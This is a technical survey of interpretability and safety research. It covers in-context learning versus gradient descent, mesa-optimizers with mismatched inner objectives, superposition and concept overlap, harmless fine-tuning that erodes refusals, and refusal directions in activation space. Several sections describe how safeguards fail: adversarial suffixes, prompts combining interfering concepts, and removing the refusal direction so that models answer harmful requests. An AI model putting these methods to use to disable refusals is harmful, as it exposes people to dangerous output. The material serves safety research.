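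They also ran the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On five datasets, the corrected score for attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both trained and untrained models. If a model that can't learn from its prompt scores as high as one that can, the score is not evidence about how in-context learning works. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but most of this gap came from one dataset.

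Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the error at the model's output determines the changes in every layer, so the update to an early layer depends on later ones. They designed a variant of gradient descent without this dependence, in which each layer predicts the next token itself and is updated using only its own error. This raised the average score for attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and for changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. Both remain low. Deutch and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the model itself, but do not rule out a looser correspondence.

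### Task recognition and Bayesian accounts

Researchers have also looked for the attention heads that in-context learning depends on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely to be predicted next. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of the most important heads in GPT-J don't fit this description. The outputs of these heads can be combined into a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without examples in its prompt.

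Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared both types of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

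Next, they disabled heads of each type by fixing their output at an average value, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance much more than disabling induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt no more than disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed intact. Earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The two measures evidently capture different abilities, though researchers have called both in-context learning.

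This shows which heads matter, but not how they calculate the function vector. They could take something like a gradient step, or they could identify a familiar task, such as naming capitals, and later layers could then produce the answer. In the second case, nothing in the model would need to reduce an error.

Bayesian accounts describe this kind of recognition mathematically. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, a 2021 proposal by Xie and colleagues is that the model uses the examples to infer which of the concepts it learned in pretraining applies. In the simplest version, the model weighs the answer for each possible task T by how probable that task is, given the examples D:

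$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T p(T\mid D)\;p(y\mid x,T)$$

Suppose the task is either to name a country's capital or to name its largest city, and both are equally likely at first. The example "France: Paris" fits both tasks, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged. "Australia: Canberra" fits only the first, unless it is a mistake. If 1% of examples contain such mistakes, the probability that the task is to name capitals rises from 50% to 99%, and the model should answer "Turkey" with "Ankara". One example is enough because the model had already learned the capitals.

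The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can both be true of the same model. On the Gaussian regression task, for example, the ideal Bayesian prediction is ridge regression, and repeated gradient steps can approximate it. Gradient descent is then a way of calculating the answer that the Bayesian account describes. The order sensitivity of language models counts against exact Bayesian inference too, because it ignores the order of independent examples.

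The language models in these direct comparisons have at most 7 billion parameters, so much larger ones might behave differently. Another limitation is that none of the comparisons involved locating a gradient-descent mechanism in a language model and then disabling it.

### Any context can be rewritten as a weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) seemed to connect prompts to weight changes without dropping the softmax. It proved that a transformer block with a context gives exactly the same output as the block without the context but with different feed-forward weights.

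The proof takes one line. Let a be the output of the attention layer for some token without the context, and a + d the output with it. The feed-forward layer multiplies this vector by its first matrix, W. As long as a is not zero,

$$\left(W+\frac{Wd\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a=Wa+Wd\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}=W(a+d)$$

The added matrix has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here Wd. For example, if W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a = (1, 1) and d = (1, −1), then W(a + d) = (4, 0). The added matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the new matrix has rows (3, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the new matrix by a also gives (4, 0). Infinitely many other matrices would work, but this one changes W the least, measured by the sum of the squared entries of the added matrix.

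The derivation works for any matrix W, any change d and any non-zero a, whether or not the model is learning. It holds even if the model has random weights or the context contains no examples. A misleading context that makes the model's answer worse also corresponds to a rank-one update, as a helpful one does. The attention layer can even be replaced by a different kind of network. Since a and d differ between tokens, the update does too, so in general no single set of new weights represents the context.

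Dherin and colleagues go on to describe the updates as gradient descent. As each token of the context arrives, the rewritten weights change by some matrix Gᵢ, and they define a loss for that step whose gradient produces exactly this change. With step size h, it is

$$L_i(W)=-\frac{1}{h}\operatorname{trace}\!\left(G_i^{\top}W\right)$$

They acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written in this way. For example, a record of daily temperatures can be. If the temperature T rises by 3 degrees one day, that day's loss is −3T, and one gradient step of size 1 adds 3 degrees. If it falls by 4 degrees the next day, the loss becomes 4T. Neither loss has a minimum, because a linear function that isn't constant can always fall further, and each loss is derived from the change it is meant to explain. So writing a model's changes in this way gives no evidence that the model is minimising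 anything.

Dherin and colleagues reply that the structure of the gradient is the interesting part. The gradient measures how much each new token changes the attention output. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, it becomes the gradient of the squared error on the examples. In a transformer trained on regression, the rewritten updates also pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples. This is evidence of learning that goes beyond the algebra, but it again comes from regression.

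Later papers extend the rewriting to more realistic architectures. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) cover every token position and block, including blocks with layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector before each layer. They tested their formula on a five-layer regression model and left tests on language models to future work.

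Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) tested language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Their method replaces the prompt with changes to two feed-forward matrices in each block and to a vector that scales the block's output. They asked Gemma 3, a language model from Google, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With the altered weights and no prompt, the model produced almost the same next-token probabilities as the original model did with the prompt.

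The prompt contained no worked examples for the model to fit. To find the altered weights, the algorithm runs the original model with the full context and records the output of each layer. It then calculates weights that reproduce those outputs, and repeats both steps for every new token. The experiment confirms that the equivalence holds accurately in a real language model, but gives no evidence about how the model arrived at its outputs.

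A fixed weight change that worked for new queries would be a more substantial finding. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single weight change to many queries at once in a single-layer model trained on regression. The more queries they used to fit it, the more accurate it became on queries they had not used.

### From gradient descent to inner optimizers

The question matters to safety researchers partly because of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A trained model that meets the definition is an inner optimizer.

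The concern is that a model's inner objective may differ from the one used to train it. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent might acquire the objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it would then skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't searching for ways to do so. Someone could describe any object as maximising an objective, such as "behave exactly like a bottle cap" for the cap, but this wouldn't show what happens inside it. The rewritings by Dai and colleagues and by Dherin and colleagues have the same limitation. They also apply to untrained models, so they can't show that training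 has produced an optimizer.

The construction for linear attention is harder to classify. Several layers that each take a gradient step reduce an error by changing the parameters of an internal predictor, which fits the part of the definition about search fairly well. A single layer fits less well because it calculates one weighted sum of labels, without comparing candidates or computing the squared error. It is also debatable whether the model "explicitly represents" its objective, since the objective appears only in the form of the update.

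The best evidence for trained inner optimizers of this kind comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence instead of the answer to a regression problem. Each element was a vector, calculated from the previous one by a matrix W\* plus random noise. Every sequence had a new W\*, so the model had to infer it from the sequence so far. The proposed inner objective at time t is the squared error of a matrix Φ on the transitions already seen:

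$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

A single layer of linear attention learned weights that implement one gradient step on this objective almost exactly. In complete transformers with softmax attention, the first attention layer copied each element into the next token, which created the pairs that the later layers needed. Replacing the softmax in any one of those later layers with linear attention lost little accuracy, provided the vectors had enough entries. A linear decoder predicted the next element more accurately from the activations of each successive layer. The error also fell with sequence length in almost the same way as the proposed algorithm's error.

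For the complete transformers, this evidence is indirect. Two different algorithms can have matching errors, and a decoder can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. The copying step is also the first half of the induction-head circuit, so finding it in a language model would not show which account is right. After copying, an induction head finds the closest match, while the proposed algorithm fits a linear relation to all the pairs.

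The evidence for gradient descent depends heavily on the training data. In a control experiment where every sequence used the same W\*, the researchers found no evidence of it in the weights and very little in the activations. The models had apparently stored the fixed rule in their weights, and they predicted accurately from very early in each sequence. Language contains both stable facts and patterns that change from one text to the next, so this result doesn't settle which kind of solution a language model would learn. Von Oswald and colleagues call their system a "concrete toy model" of inner optimisation and say that more work is needed outside such controlled settings.

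### Fitting a regression and pursuing a goal

Even if a large language model contained the same algorithm, it might not have goals of the kind that worry Hubinger and colleagues. The inner objective in these experiments concerns only the numbers in the current sequence. The model can lower the error only by adjusting Φ, which affects nothing but its predictions. Φ exists in the activations, so the process restarts with each sequence, and the number of layers limits the number of steps. An agent with a goal in the outside world would have to represent possible states of that world and choose its outputs for their effects on it.

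The experiments contain a harmless example of an inner objective that suits the training data better than a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained models regression prompts in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. In the training data, each element could be predicted from the one before, so the models treated every neighbouring pair as an example. With n examples, they learned from n correct pairs (x₁ with y₁) and n − 1 meaningless ones (y₁ with x₂). As a result, their error rose briefly before it fell. Language models sometimes show the same pattern, although it could have other causes there. Training a single separator token to place between the examples improved the regression models' predictions considerably.

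This is the kind of mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe, but here it only made a prediction less accurate. It would be dangerous only if the model also had an objective about something outside the prompt and could plan for it. To get evidence of this, researchers would need to find a representation of an objective inside a model, alter it, and see whether the model then worked towards the altered objective in unfamiliar situations.

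Learning that language models don't use gradient descent in context wouldn't be reassuring either, because a network could run a different kind of search, such as comparing the predicted outcomes of several plans. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a link between internal search and coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. A model could therefore behave as if it had a consistent and harmful goal without containing any optimizer.

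## Whether concepts are orthogonal in real models

The safety theorem of Wei and colleagues assumes that concepts are orthogonal vectors in activation space. A similar claim about weights is that fine-tuning on harmless data should leave refusals intact, because it moves the weights in directions orthogonal to those that safety depends on. The two claims need separate evidence because activations change with every prompt, while weights change only in training.

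### Exact and near orthogonality

LLaMA-7B's token vectors have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can be exactly orthogonal to one another. A language model's vocabulary alone contains tens of thousands of tokens. If a model gives every token or concept its own direction, most pairs can at best be nearly orthogonal.

Near orthogonality is easy to achieve in a large space. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine similarity with a typical size of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. Among 100,000 random directions, one would expect only about one pair with a cosine beyond ±0.1. A careful arrangement cannot push all the overlaps much below 1/64. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on the largest overlap among N vectors of length one in d dimensions:

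$$\text{largest overlap}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{N-1}}$$

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.015.

But small overlaps can add up. Suppose a model reads one concept by taking the dot product of its activation with that concept's direction, while 1,000 other concepts are active at full strength. Each changes the reading by about 1/64. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √1000/64, or 0.5, half the reading the concept itself would produce. With only ten other active concepts, the interference is about 0.05. If all 1,000 overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be about 15.6.

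### Superposition in a small network

Superposition is the storing of more concepts than there are dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n numbers called features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

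$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on the features the researchers designate as important.

Without the ReLU, a network with m hidden dimensions stores the m most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how often each feature is zero. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, the network stored two of them in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, as it would without the ReLU. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their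 directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why rarity matters. Suppose W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then h = 1 and the raw readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features have a value of 1, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is independently active 5% of the time, both are active only 0.25% of the time. A network that stored only the first feature would lose the second whenever it was active, which is 5% of the time.

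In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature also produces small false readings for its two neighbours. A negative offset can push these readings below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Features that often co-occur get orthogonal directions if there are enough dimensions and similar directions if there aren't. Features that never co-occur tend to get opposite directions, because the interference between them does no harm during training.

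This could matter for jailbreaks because an attacker chooses the prompt and can deliberately combine features that interfere strongly with each other. Superposition works well on ordinary data because such features rarely appear together. If language models follow the same pattern, wrapping a request for bomb-making instructions in a bedtime story would combine concepts with negative overlaps. Negative overlaps help the attacker, as calculated earlier for the safety theorem.

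Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the regular shapes are at least partly specific to their small network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats their diagram of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map, because real networks also contain normalisation and attention.

### Overlaps in real language models

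Liu and colleagues tested two predictions of a slightly modified version of this network. When the network stores all its features, the average squared overlap between their directions falls in proportion to 1/m. The error from interference falls at the same rate for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They compared these predictions with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model's output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and they treated each row as the direction of one feature. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the unpredictability of language, the models' prediction error fell as m to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted exponent of −1.

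This is good evidence that language models represent more tokens than they have dimensions, with typically small overlaps. It is weaker evidence for the account of how training arranges them, since random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Wider language models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the improvement comes from depth. They also did not test for pentagons or for the arrangement of correlated features.

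A particular pair of concepts may also overlap much more or less than the average pair of tokens. In the small network, the common features were nearly orthogonal, while the rare ones overlapped more. Some dangerous topics are rare in ordinary text, so their overlaps could be larger than average.

### Angles depend on the inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch pointed out that the angle between two concepts depends on how one measures it. A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of a vector λ for the context with a vector γ for each possible token, and then applying the softmax. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can change both sets of vectors with an invertible matrix A without affecting the predictions:

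$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma)=\lambda\cdot\gamma$$

The angles between token directions change, however. Suppose two concepts correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), it leaves the first direction unchanged and maps the second to (0, 1), making them orthogonal. A suitable matrix can do this for any two directions that don't lie on the same line.

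Park, Choe and Veitch therefore proposed a "causal" inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of a person in it. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), their method also maps the directions that distinguish output words to matching directions in the context vectors, but it handles only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. The framework makes independent concepts orthogonal by definition, but whether one inner product works for all of them at once still has to be tested.

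There is less freedom inside a transformer, because the normalisation layers use the ordinary length of a vector, which rotations preserve but most other matrices do not. Each attention head also has its own inner product, which compares vectors a and b as (W_K a) · (W_Q b), where W_K and W_Q are the head's key and query matrices. Concepts that are orthogonal in the activations can overlap strongly under this measure, and vice versa.

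The cosine between two concept vectors is therefore a poor test of the safety theorem's assumption. A better test would be to add a harmless concept to a model's activations and measure the change in the attention scores or in the reading of harmfulness.

### Concepts that are not fixed directions

Some concepts take up more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year each as points around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday.

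If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. The days are then far from orthogonal to one another, although the plane that contains them may be nearly orthogonal to other concepts. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that express uncertainty between two weekdays.

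Where information falls along a concept's direction can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied directions that correlate with properties such as factuality. Information that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can appear as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This mainly affects information about the conversation's topic, while generic information usually stays in place. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

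In the safety theorem, a role-play only dilutes the harmful concept. These findings suggest that role-play might also change where harmful content lies along that concept's direction. If so, a measure of harmfulness calibrated on short prompts could fail in a long conversation.

### When near orthogonality is good enough

Near orthogonality is usually good enough for the theorem's own calculation if the overlaps are random. With k harmless concepts and overlaps of about 1/64, interference changes the reading of the harmful concept by roughly √k/64 of its size, which is 3% for four harmless concepts and 16% for 100.

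A model can work despite overlaps between concept directions when few concepts are active at once, the overlaps have mixed signs, and the next layer filters out small readings. These conditions may hold most of the time on ordinary text.

An attacker can look for exceptions, such as harmless concepts whose negative overlaps with the harmful one add up. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A safety claim about hostile prompts therefore needs evidence about the worst combinations an attacker can find, which the average overlap doesn't provide.

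### Harmless fine-tuning and the weights

The hope that harmless fine-tuning will miss the safety directions rests on a similar calculation. Let Δθ be the change in all of a model's weights. For small changes, the resulting loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the probabilities of the model's answers to safety-related prompts. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and its safety depends on only 1,000 directions. On average, a random update then has only one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

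In practice, fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B with 63.6%, up from 7.3%. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples brought Llama's compliance rate down to 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%.

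They also compared the gradient for each Alpaca example with one from harmful training data, and picked the 100 examples with the least similar gradients. In a version of Llama with 256 extra safety examples, training on these 100 raised harmful compliance from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. So avoiding conflicting gradients reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage to the model. This is less plausible for Qwen, which lost fewer than five points on MMLU after 100 examples while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 56 points.

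### A fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out orthogonal to the safety directions and still curve towards them. Their theory has three conditions:

1. Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in weight space.
2. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is nearly orthogonal to these directions at first.
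3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path of training towards them.

If g is the gradient at the start and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives, then after a short training time t the weights have changed by

$$\Delta\theta(t)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

The first term has no component in the safety directions, but the second may have one. If it does, movement in those directions grows with t², and the loss of safety, which is proportional to the square of that movement, grows with t⁴.

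An example with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Let x be a weight that doesn't affect safety and z one that does. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − xz and the loss of safety is ½z². Under gradient descent in very small steps,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=1+z,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=x$$

At first only x changes, and x ≈ t. As x grows, it increases z, so z ≈ t²/2 and the loss of safety is about t⁴/8. Doubling the training time makes this loss about 16 times as large.

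However, the general proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss of safety has an error that can be as large as the cube of the distance travelled, which is proportional to t³. The proof subtracts this error from a term of order t⁴. For short times, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the resulting lower bound may be negative.

A new calculation with the same two weights shows that the gap matters. If the loss of safety is ½(z − x²/2)², all three conditions still hold, but training follows a curved valley where safety is almost unaffected. The loss then grows as t⁸ and is about 0.00003 at t = 0.5, whereas the fourth-power formula gives 0.008. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the safety directions to rotate during training, but they must also assume that the pull towards those directions outweighs the rotation. That proof also contains the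 t³ term.

Even a complete proof would apply only to models that meet the conditions. To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was inevitable, because an estimate from 100 answers can have at most 100 active directions, but that limit doesn't explain the steep decline they found among the leading directions.

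They also calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from random projections of the weight changes caused by fine-tuning. Across seven datasets and two small models, the score mostly separated harmless data from harmful data, such as bad medical advice, when they fine-tuned all the weights. With LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

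The harmless datasets had low scores, but some of them made answers much more harmful. For example, 100 school mathematics problems raised the average harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Risky financial advice raised it to 3.78.

Springer and colleagues criticise the orthogonality argument for treating the geometry as flat and fixed. Their own theory is also a local approximation, and they did not test whether real fine-tuning stays within the range where it holds. Neither of their experiments measured the curvature in the third condition or how the damage grows over time. They say that calculating the curvature is too expensive, but the theory needs only the product (∇g)g, which two gradients can approximate:

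$$(\nabla g)\,g\approx\frac{g(\theta+h\,g)-g(\theta)}{h}$$

A test that needs less compute would record the average log-probability of safe answers during the first steps of training, with a small, constant step size. If doubling the number of steps makes the drop in this average about 16 times as large, the result supports the fourth-power law. If the drop is only about four times as large, the update probably overlapped with the safety directions from the start.

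### Whether safety has directions of its own

Overlap from the start is plausible if safety and general learning depend on the same directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each update lay in those directions.

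Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared length along the main directions as along random ones. But changes along the main directions had larger effects than random changes of the same size, increasing mathematical accuracy when the data were mathematical and harmfulness when the data were harmful.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to use these directions as a defence. They fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the main directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, with less damage to accuracy.

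These results count against defences that try to filter out harmful changes by projection. They also weaken the case for Springer and colleagues' theory, because an update with only a chance-level share of its length in influential directions can do damage immediately, without any curvature to steer it there. That share need not be tiny, since a subspace built from 1% of the directions in every weight matrix has far more than 1,000 dimensions. Still, Ponkshe and colleagues tested only certain ways of choosing the directions, and another choice might isolate safety better.

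Ponkshe and colleagues conclude from their analysis of activations that safety is not linearly separable, which goes further than their evidence. They compared the main directions in which activations varied for mathematics prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. But two groups of activations can vary along the same 100 directions and still differ by a constant shift along one of them, which a linear classifier would detect. Ri and colleagues found a linear signal of this general kind when they trained a classifier to predict refusals.

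### Damage near the output

Guo and colleagues think that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but that this recognition no longer leads it to refuse, and they place the problem in the last layers. In the final layer's feed-forward output matrix, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples increased the largest curvature measured on refusals by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on science questions.

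The increase in curvature could partly be an effect of the lost refusals instead of their cause. Guo and colleagues estimated the curvature from the gradients of fixed refusal answers, and these gradients grow when a model assigns those answers lower probability. For a single token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its raw score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.25. This effect doesn't explain why the curvature fell in the middle layers, so the location of the increase may still be informative.

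Another experiment replaced the final layer's activation at the first token of the answer with the one from the model before fine-tuning. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. A high figure was almost certain because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer. The same replacement had less effect in earlier layers. This result is more informative because it suggests that the late layers contribute to the change.

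Refusals also return quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. In the Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, forcing the answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. In the model with 256 extra safety examples, the same method cut harmful compliance only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

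Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's knowledge about safety survives. But even a model without safety training might continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal, so the experiment needs such a model as a control. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers another possible explanation for the fast recovery with new examples. Its theory of how training shifts probability between safe and unsafe answers predicts that earlier safety training makes a model respond faster when it is trained on safety data again.

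Restricting the weight update delays the damage to refusals. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Llama model on 100 harmless examples, harmful compliance was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, it had reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data therefore has to test its refusals again, even if the first updates looked safe.

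## Whether refusal is a single number

In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, a model refuses when one safety score reaches a threshold. Refusal in a real model could be a single number in three senses. One direction in activation space might represent it, one adjustable quantity might control it, or every answer might lie on one scale from full compliance to outright refusal. These claims need separate tests, because one quantity could control refusal even if no single direction represents it.

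### The refusal direction

The idea that one direction governs refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. Doing this at different layers and tokens gave them many candidate directions. They kept the one that changed refusals most effectively with the fewest side effects, and called it the refusal direction.

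Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction, so that every activation had a reading of zero along it, made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused. Removal barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

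"Mediated by a single direction" means that changing the activations along one direction changes whether the model refuses. This leaves open whether other directions would have the same effect and whether the model also uses other information to decide. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the direction. They also say that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger".

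"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" includes results that suggest refusals have other sources too. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models.

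They also studied one jailbreak, a computer-generated suffix, in Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered the reading along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to this reading had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A jailbreak can therefore work by lowering one number, as the safety theorem assumes. But in this case a few tokens drew attention away from the request, whereas in the theorem every harmless concept dilutes the harmful one equally. This evidence comes from one suffix and one model.

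### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other directions with the same effects. They wanted directions that make refusal steadily more likely as more is added. Removing such a direction should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of these directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

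$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

where the vectors bᵢ are orthogonal and the λᵢ are not all zero. The λᵢ cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction would work against the others.

Some directions in a cone are more effective than others. Among 256 random directions tested from each cone, the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

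A cone of refusal directions is compatible with a single refusal score. Suppose a model refuses when w · x is large enough, where w is the sum of five orthogonal unit vectors, scaled to length one. Each of the five has a dot product of 1/√5, about 0.45, with w, and every other unit vector in their cone has a larger one. Adding any of these vectors to x therefore raises the score. With N directions, the smallest dot product is 1/√N, which would explain why the weakest directions get weaker in larger cones.

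Removing a direction is a more demanding test. In the same example, removing one of the five directions at a single layer lowers the score of an activation that points along w by only a fifth. Wollschläger and colleagues removed directions at every layer, and removing a single direction often had a large effect. Either the losses accumulate from layer to layer, or different directions affect different parts of the mechanism.

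They tested this by asking whether the directions are independent. If two directions are orthogonal, removing one leaves the activations' component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but it can still change that component in later layers because those layers are non-linear. The researchers found a refusal direction orthogonal to the one obtained by subtracting averages, and removing either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore call two directions "representationally independent" only if removing one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged in every layer they examine.

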